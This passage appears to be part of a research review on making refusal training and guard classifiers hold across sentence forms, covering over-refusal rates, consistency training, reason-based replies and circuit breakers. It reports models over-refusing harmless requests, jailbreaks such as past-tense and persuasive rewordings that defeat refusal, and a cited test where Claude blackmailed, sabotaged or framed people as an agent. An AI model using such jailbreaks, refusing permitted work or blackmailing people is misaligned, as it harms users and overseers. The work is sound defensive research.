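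Rewriting only the harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness made the guard flag nearly every harmful indirect request. But the guard also flagged 16.1% of harmless messages rewritten indirectly, compared with 0.7% of the same messages in their original wording. Indirect rewrites had appeared in training only with the label "unsafe", so the guard learned to associate indirectness with harm. When Karne repeated the experiment on Llama Guard 3, the false alarm rate on indirect messages was 38%.

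Replacing the ordinary messages with harmless requests at the same three levels cut this rate to 1.1%. The guard still flagged 89% of the harmful indirect requests, and it did better on the unseen benchmarks than before retraining.

Developers more often try to reduce false alarms by adding hard negatives, which are safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, and the guard's score on unseen benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, the same as before any retraining. On requests that use persuasion, it fell from 36% to 3.5%. OR-Bench's requests are often indirect and close to a dangerous subject, much like persuasive attacks, but all of them are labelled safe. The guard apparently learned to treat requests written this way as safe.

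Adding OR-Bench slightly improved the guard's results on the 105 test requests, from 89% to 91%. Those requests came from the same sources as the training data and used the same kind of rewriting. A developer who tested only on held-out requests from the original collection would have missed the harm that OR-Bench did elsewhere.

These results support including both harmful and harmless requests in every form in the training set, because a form that appears under only one label can become a shortcut to that label. The proportion of harmful requests should also be similar across forms, as in the formula for the audit. If a set has 100 harmful conditionals and one harmless one, a model can get all but one of them right by treating every conditional as harmful.

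The same rule applies to vocabulary. Retraining on harmful requests raised false alarms on XSTest because the harmless examples contained few alarming words. Karne reduced them to 4.8% by adding a second set of 450 harmless requests that contain such words, written at all three levels of explicitness. This version of the guard also had an extra penalty for changing its verdict on harmless text. For a harmless request x, training minimized

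−log p(safe | x) + w Σₖ sₖ(log sₖ − log tₖ).

The first term rewards the correct label. In the second, k runs over the guard's possible verdicts, sₖ is the retrained guard's probability for verdict k, and tₖ is the original guard's. The sum is zero if the two guards agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The weight w scales this penalty, and values from 0.3 to 10 gave similar results.

The training set also needs ordinary harmless text. When Karne replaced it with the requests with alarming words, the guard gave 7 to 11% of everyday messages a score close to 1. Keeping false alarms at 1% then required such a high threshold that the guard caught only 18% of harmful requests on the unseen benchmarks.

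### Harmless counterparts and refusal triggers

The best evidence on choosing harmless examples for chat models comes from work on refusal triggers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for harmless parts of a harmful training request that the model comes to associate with refusal. For instance, if the harmful requests often begin "Can you help me", the model may start to refuse other requests that begin the same way.

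To find these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request and keep as much of the rest as possible. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests. After training only on refusals, it refused 100%.

The researchers then used 248 such requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless half of a training set. They compared this with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The table shows the results for the same Llama 3 model.

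| Measure | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| JBB-Behaviors harmless lookalikes refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

Training on a small set of matched harmful and harmless requests caused far less over-refusal than training on a much larger general set, but the rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench was seven points higher. When Xue and colleagues made the harmless requests less similar to the harmful ones by dropping a detail from each, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to 55%, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 8% to 3%.

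The comparison probably exaggerates how bad general data are. Training on them left the model so impaired that it refused 96% of school mathematics problems, but the same data caused no such refusals with reinforcement learning. Even with matched requests, the model refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes, compared with 10% before training. The researchers also detected refusals with a list of phrases, which misses implicit refusals.

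The method still suits a training set that covers many forms, because removing only the harmful part of a conditional usually leaves a harmless conditional. Each form then appears under both labels with little extra work. Xue and colleagues did not measure grammatical form, so whether this would close the gaps between forms is untested.

Using a model to write the harmful versions can also skew the data. When the rewriting model kept refusing an example, Klerings and colleagues wrote the harmful version by hand for the test set but dropped the example from the training set, which probably made the training set milder. Karne found that judge models sometimes reported a clear difference in explicitness between two versions when little of the text had changed, and removed 24 sets for this reason.

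### Setting the share of refusals

In the clearest experiment on training proportions, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They varied only the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. They then tested the model on 50 other harmful requests, with 20 tries each, and on 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

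| Share of refusals in training | Harmless lookalikes refused | ASR, direct requests | ASR, past-tense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3% | 0% | 74% |
| 2% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| 5% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 32% | 0% | 2% |
| 30% | 61% | 0% | 0% |

The first row's attack rates are from the original test of all 100 harmful requests. A refusal share of 5% brought the past-tense rate to zero, and larger shares only increased over-refusal. At 2%, the model was still vulnerable but refused few harmless requests. The best share for this model was therefore probably between 2% and 5%, but it could be quite different for another model or dataset.

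Because the number of refusals was fixed, raising their share from 2% to 30% meant cutting the ordinary conversations from about 19,300 to about 920. Part of the rise in over-refusal may come from having less ordinary data. Nearly all the past-tense questions about alarming subjects in the training data probably also called for a refusal. The harmless lookalikes were commands, so the test could not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions about history.

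There is no standard ratio. *Mood Matters* used 1% safety examples, while *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes safety training sets with one harmful request for every two harmless ones. Karne trained guards on equal numbers of each, but a developer can reset a guard's threshold after training. A chat model has no such threshold, so a poor ratio is harder to correct.

The wording of the refusals matters as well as their number. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* uses 20 different refusal sentences to avoid overfitting to any one of them, but they are all stock refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* compares training on answers that give a refusal sentence followed by a reason with training on answers that give only the reason. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions. The model fully answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when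 the training answers included the refusal sentence, and 71% when they gave only reasons. The model trained with the refusal sentence refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon.

Reasons that named the specific action in the request raised this to 80%. This gain came with little loss of safety, since harmful answers stayed between 2% and 6% on two sets of plain harmful requests in all three versions. Developers who add many new forms may therefore be able to offset some of the over-refusal by changing the replies, though nobody has tested the two changes together.

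### Holding out requests and forms

A developer who trains a model on "How do people descale a kettle?" and tests it on "How did people descale a kettle?" can't tell whether it has learned about past-tense questions or only about kettles, so all versions of one request must go in the same set. Karne split the data this way, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested on different requests from those they trained on.

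Holding out requests shows whether a model can apply a familiar form to a new subject. To find out whether it has learned something more general, the developer must also leave a form out of training altogether. Suppose the form is the conditional. As in the transfer table, the share of protection that carries over from the other forms is

(A₀ − A₁) / (A₀ − A₂),

where A₀ is the ASR on conditionals with no refusal training, A₁ is the ASR after training on every form except conditionals, and A₂ is the ASR after training on every form.

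The commands-only copy in *Mood Matters* allows a rough version of this calculation, with A₁ measured after training on commands alone. Carry-over was about 6% for conditionals, or (90 − 85) / (90 − 8), and about 53% for present-tense questions. For statements it was slightly over 100%, because the commands-only copy did a little better than the mixed one. Training on a single form is therefore enough to cover some other forms, but not all of them.

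No study appears to have trained a model on a varied set of forms and tested it on one left out. All eight forms in the *Mood Matters* test were also in its mixed training data. Karne trained on all three levels of explicitness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the future tense before the repair, but reported only direct and past-tense requests after it. Each experiment shows that adding a form to the training data helps with that form, but not how far the benefit carries over to forms left out.

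Karne's unseen benchmarks come closest to testing new forms. They include slang, misspellings, translations and persuasion from SORRY-Bench. After training on harmful and harmless rewrites, the guard flagged 36% of the persuasive requests, up from 8%. That suggests some generalization, but Karne's indirect rewrites could include a pretext or a story, so persuasion was not a completely new form.

Holding out all questions, or all hypotheticals, is a harder test than holding out only past-tense questions while training on present- and future-tense ones. A developer could also train copies of a model on two, four and six forms, with the same total number of examples, and test them all on two forms left out of all the training sets. If the attack success rate on those two forms falls as the number of training forms rises, the variety is helping.

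The test requests should come from a different writer than the training requests. Klerings and colleagues used the same model and the same instructions to rewrite both, so their mixed copy may partly have learned to recognize that model's phrasing, such as the way it usually opens a conditional. Testing on a second set of requests, written by people or a different model, could check this.

After retraining, the developer should report harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests for every form, including the held-out ones. The harmless requests need to be rewritten into the same forms as the harmful ones. Repeating the training with different random seeds, as Karne did three times for each guard, shows how much the results vary by chance.

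None of this requires unusual resources. Each training run in *Mood Matters* took about five hours on two GPUs, so leaving out each of the eight forms in turn would take eight runs, or about 40 hours on the same machine, plus testing time.

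## Training for the same decision in every form

A training set that covers eight grammatical forms still leaves out reported speech, embedded clauses and any wording its writers didn't think of. Some methods are meant to work on wordings outside the training set. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a reworded request as it responds to the plain one. Other methods train the model on reasons for its decisions, or change how refusal works inside it. Researchers have tested most of these methods on jailbreaks or other misbehaviour, so it is largely an inference that they would help with different sentence forms.

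### Copying the plain answer

Many models already refuse nearly every harmful command. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used such correct answers as training data. The output version of their method has four steps:

1. Send the model a plain request and save its answer.
2. Reword the request or add text around it.
3. Keep the pair if the plain answer was right and the new version gets a worse one.
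4. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the new version.

Training lowers the same sum as in ordinary refusal training, with the new version x′ as the request and the model's own saved answer as the reply:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ ... yₜ₋₁).

If a model had to refuse "Explain how to descale a kettle", its refusal would become the training answer for "If someone wanted to descale a kettle, how would they do it?"

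James Chua, Edward Rees and colleagues introduced the method to reduce sycophancy and similar biases. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also applied it to jailbreaks, including role-play and harmful requests placed in long lists of harmless ones. They trained each model on 830 to 1,330 pairs. On ClearHarm, a public set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

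The trained model also refused many more harmless requests. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, so every saved answer was a refusal. A model can fit such data by refusing anything with unusual text around it, much as Karne's guard learned to flag indirect wording that appeared only in harmful examples. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless lookalikes with helpful answers would reduce this problem, but they didn't test it.

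If developers save the model's own answers as training data, they don't have to rewrite a dataset whenever the refusal policy changes. The researchers also expected these answers to be better training material than answers from older models, but the evidence was mixed. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results on sycophancy than training on the model's own answers. However, on one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better after training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after training on its own.

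### Copying the internal state

The activation version tries to make the model process both requests in the same way. It lowers the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖hₜ,ₗ(x′) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(x)‖².

Here h is a hidden state in the model during training, and h⁰ is the matching hidden state in the original model, which stays fixed. The double bars denote the distance between the two.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching hidden states would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its hidden states with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the user's answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they replaced the states in only one layer, it avoided the user's answer 65% of the time.

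The output and activation versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but the output version was much better against jailbreaks. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

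The harmless sets contained only 191 prompts between them, so the right-hand figures could be off by several points.

The activation version would have an extra problem with sentence forms. Training became unstable when the researchers matched every position, so they matched only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. "Explain how to descale a kettle." and "I would like to know how to descale a kettle." share their last five words. The conditional ends "how would they do it?" and shares none of them, so the method can match only the markers that the chat format adds after a message. It therefore has the most tokens to match on statements, which models already refuse reliably, and the fewest on conditionals.

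Matching the markers alone could still have some effect, because Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the last marker. The activation version also gave some protection against jailbreaks that add text to the end of a request.

The two versions change the model differently. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, output training made the model's answers to different wordings more alike, but its hidden states moved further apart. So a model can learn to give the same answer to two wordings while still processing them differently.

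### Training on the model's own attempts

Output training uses a fixed set of saved answers. According to Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, this leads models to memorize the wordings in the training set. "On-policy" means that the model learns from text it writes during training. At each step, it answers the reworded request x′. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request x and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training then lowers the average of

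δₜ = log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ ... yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ ... yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability from the model in training and p₀ is the probability from the frozen copy.

Suppose the model opens its answer to a conditional with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 80%, while the frozen copy gives "Sure" 1% after the plain command. The gap in log probability is log 80, or about 4.4, so training makes that opening less likely. If the model had opened with "Sorry", at 10% against 90% for the copy, the gap would be about −2.2, and training would make "Sorry" more likely.

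Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbreak versions, then tested them on 100 other requests. Before training, 32% to 38% of the jailbreaks succeeded. Afterwards, at most 1% succeeded with on-policy training and 4% with output training.

In a harder test, a second language model practised attacking each defended model and could try wordings outside the training set. It succeeded on an average of 97% of requests against the untrained models. After output training, it succeeded on about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The two methods were about equal on gpt-oss-20b, but output training caused much more over-refusal there. The paper's abstract gives a weaker average for output training, 87% of attacks stopped, which doesn't match these figures.

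This is the best evidence that consistency training carries over to wordings nobody listed, since the attacker chose them after the defence was in place. But the attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed amount of practice, and a stronger one might do better. The researchers also didn't report results by grammatical form.

On-policy training did less damage to other abilities than training on saved answers. After jailbreak training with saved answers, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on each of three tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability. In the sycophancy experiments, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with saved answers and at most about 7 with on-policy training. On-policy training takes more computing time, because the model has to write new answers throughout training and the frozen copy has to score them.

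### When copying spreads a mistake

All versions of consistency training assume that the plain answer is right. For example, if Gemma-2 2B made the same decision on each conditional as on the matching command, it would give none of its 24 harmful answers to conditionals in the eight-form test. But it would also refuse 17 more harmless conditionals, because it is more cautious with both harmful and harmless commands. A developer could avoid this by training on the answer from whichever form got the right decision, which might be the command for a harmful request and the conditional for a harmless one.

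If the model makes the wrong decision on every form of a request, an instruction may help. Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes to toddlers, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the fact too. On topics absent from training, this worked better than saved answers for two of three models and equally well for the third. The safety facts also made Llama-3.1-8B somewhat more cautious on harmless prompts. A developer could give the frozen copy a refusal policy in the same way, as long as the copy applied it correctly.

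Consistency training can also entrench a fault that appears in every wording. If a model refuses a harmless request in all eight forms, the training has no better response to copy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models in which they had deliberately created faults. The training suppressed some brittle faults, such as exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially sycophancy. They recommend correcting coherent faults before the training and retesting the model against attacks afterwards. These artificial faults may behave differently from those that arise in ordinary development.

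The choice of training pairs matters too. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 27B against one problem at a time and tested it on others. One problem was frustration, in which repeated rejection by the user leads the model to write replies that resemble distress. The table's sycophancy column shows how strongly a user's wrong answer influences the model, relative to a value of 1 for the untrained model. The "internal version" of the training matched activity in the model's feed-forward layers.

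| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Frustration (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy, internal version | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks, output version | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration, output version | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against frustration taught the model to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a jailbreak. Pairs made only from harmless requests could teach a model to answer harmful requests in every form, so the pairs need to include both requests it should answer and requests it should refuse.

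In this test, jailbreak training had almost no effect on jailbreaks, a very different result from the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and the training data both differed, and Gautam and colleagues found that the effect varied between models. Their training hardly changed scores on samples from two general benchmarks, so not every model collapses as gpt-oss-20b did.

Some rewordings change the request itself. If a command to explain descaling gets a refusal, copying that refusal to "When did people start descaling kettles?" teaches the model to refuse a question about history. The developer should therefore first remove pairs in which the rewording changes what the answer would provide. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. A user who mentions that a kettle is made of aluminium needs an answer that takes the metal into account.

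### Training on reasons

A model that has learned why a request is harmful might apply that reason to wordings that weren't in its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found some support for this in a different setting. In their fictional tests, Claude acted as an agent in an organization and could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

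The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, which lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then told the model that wrote the examples to take values such as openness and respect for human decisions seriously, and removed that instruction before training. The new examples contained more ethical reasoning, and the best set lowered the rate to about 3%. The AI made the right choice in both sets, so the improvement came from how the replies were written. The added reasoning is a likely cause, but the replies may also have been better in other ways.

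In a third set, an AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of this set worked as well as 85 million tokens of the agent examples, and the model also did better on a broader test of alignment. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. The full procedure had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, and omitting that step raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%.

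In a separate experiment, the researchers kept users' harmful requests unchanged but varied the setting, adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more complex system prompts. Training with these additions produced a small but significant further improvement on the agent tests.

Kutasov and colleagues don't report results by sentence form. Training that carries over from advice in a chat to action as an agent may not carry over from a command to a conditional, even though the second change looks much smaller. The past-tense results show that a change that looks small to a reader can still defeat refusal. Surface details also mattered in the agent tests, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

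Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Developers might also teach principles earlier, before a model learns to refuse particular requests. Klerings and colleagues suggest this as future work and cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which according to its subtitle improves how alignment training generalizes. They didn't test the approach on their eight forms, so any benefit across sentence forms is again an inference.

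### Explaining without a stock refusal

Training on reasons without a stock refusal sentence reduced over-refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way fully answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts, but only 44% when every reason in training began with "Thank you for asking!" A fixed opening therefore caused much of the over-refusal, even when it wasn't a refusal. The model fully answered 39% when trained with a single refusal sentence and 55% when trained with fifteen different ones, still well below 71%.

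Another experiment added the refusal sentence only to replies to harmful requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 36 of 50 harmless questions about shooting, down from 44. It answered about as many questions about drugs, killing and stealing as before, but fewer about money. About 51 training examples were therefore enough to tie refusal more closely to one word.

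A stock refusal might become tied to a grammatical form in the same way. A refusal whose reason names the requested action would be less likely to, because the action stays the same when the mood or tense changes. *Refuse without Refusal* doesn't report results by sentence form, but repeating the experiment with commands in place of the word "shoot" would test this directly.

Leaving out the refusal sentence had little effect on safety overall. Across four jailbreak benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to an average of 20% of requests after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both the reasons and the refusal sentence. On one set of plain harmful requests, however, the rate was 6% with reasons alone and 2% with both.

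### Deeper alignment and circuit breakers

Only two of the defences covered here have results for different sentence forms, and neither eliminated the differences in refusal between those forms. Klerings and colleagues tested versions of open models that other researchers had already trained.

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that starts to comply often continues. Deeper alignment adds training examples in which a reply starts to help with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. In Gemma-2 9B, this training reduced the gap in ASR@10 between commands and the worst form from 25 points to 19. The test used only 100 requests, so part of that small improvement could be chance.

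The limited effect makes sense because the method teaches a model to stop after a bad start, not to recognize the same request when it is phrased as a conditional instead of a command. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by training a model to switch to its plain answer from a random point in a harmful reply, but they leave that experiment for future work.

Circuit-breaker training redirects the hidden states that harmful requests produce, so that the model writes incoherent text instead of a useful answer. The method should work for any wording if the model represents harm the same way each time. In Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, harmful commands reliably triggered the circuit breakers, but harmful requests in other forms mostly got ordinary refusals. The models also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

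This result means that the circuit breakers added less protection for forms other than commands. It doesn't mean that those forms got harmful answers, since an ordinary refusal is still safe. It also casts some doubt on the claim that models represent harm equally well in every form, because circuit breakers depend on that representation. The harm signal may be weaker in forms other than commands, or the circuit breakers may have learned to respond to some feature of the commands in their training data.

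### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Measured benefit | Main weakness | Results by sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training, output version | Right answers to plain requests, and rewordings | ClearHarm attack rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% | Over-refusal, and severe loss of ability in one model | None |
| Consistency training, activation version | The same, plus shared tokens and access to hidden states | Less sycophancy, with little over-refusal | 38% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded | None |
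| Consistency training, on-policy version | The same as the output version, plus more computing time | Stopped nearly all attacks by a trained attacker | Copies any mistake in the plain answer | None |
| Replies with ethical reasoning | Carefully written replies | Misbehaviour in agent tests fell from 22% to about 3% | Depends heavily on the quality of the replies | None |
| Reasons without a stock refusal | Edited safety examples | Share of safe prompts answered rose from 39% to 71% | Slightly more harmful answers on one test | None |
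| Deeper alignment | Replies that begin to comply and then refuse | Gap between forms fell from 25 to 19 points | Most of the gap remained | Gemma-2 9B |
| Circuit breakers | Access to hidden states during training | Reliable on harmful commands | Rarely triggered by other forms, and more over-refusal | Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B |

On-policy consistency training looks like the most promising way to get the same decision in every sentence form. It doesn't need the two wordings to share tokens, and it could use matched rewrites like those Klerings and colleagues made as training pairs. They saw more harmful answers to commands when they spread a fixed number of safety examples over several forms. Consistency training might avoid this because it would start from a model that already refuses commands.

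Training on reasons could come first, because it can improve the decisions that consistency training then copies. That order would fit Africa and Mani's advice to correct coherent faults before consistency training. Nobody appears to have tried the two in sequence on requests that differ only in form.
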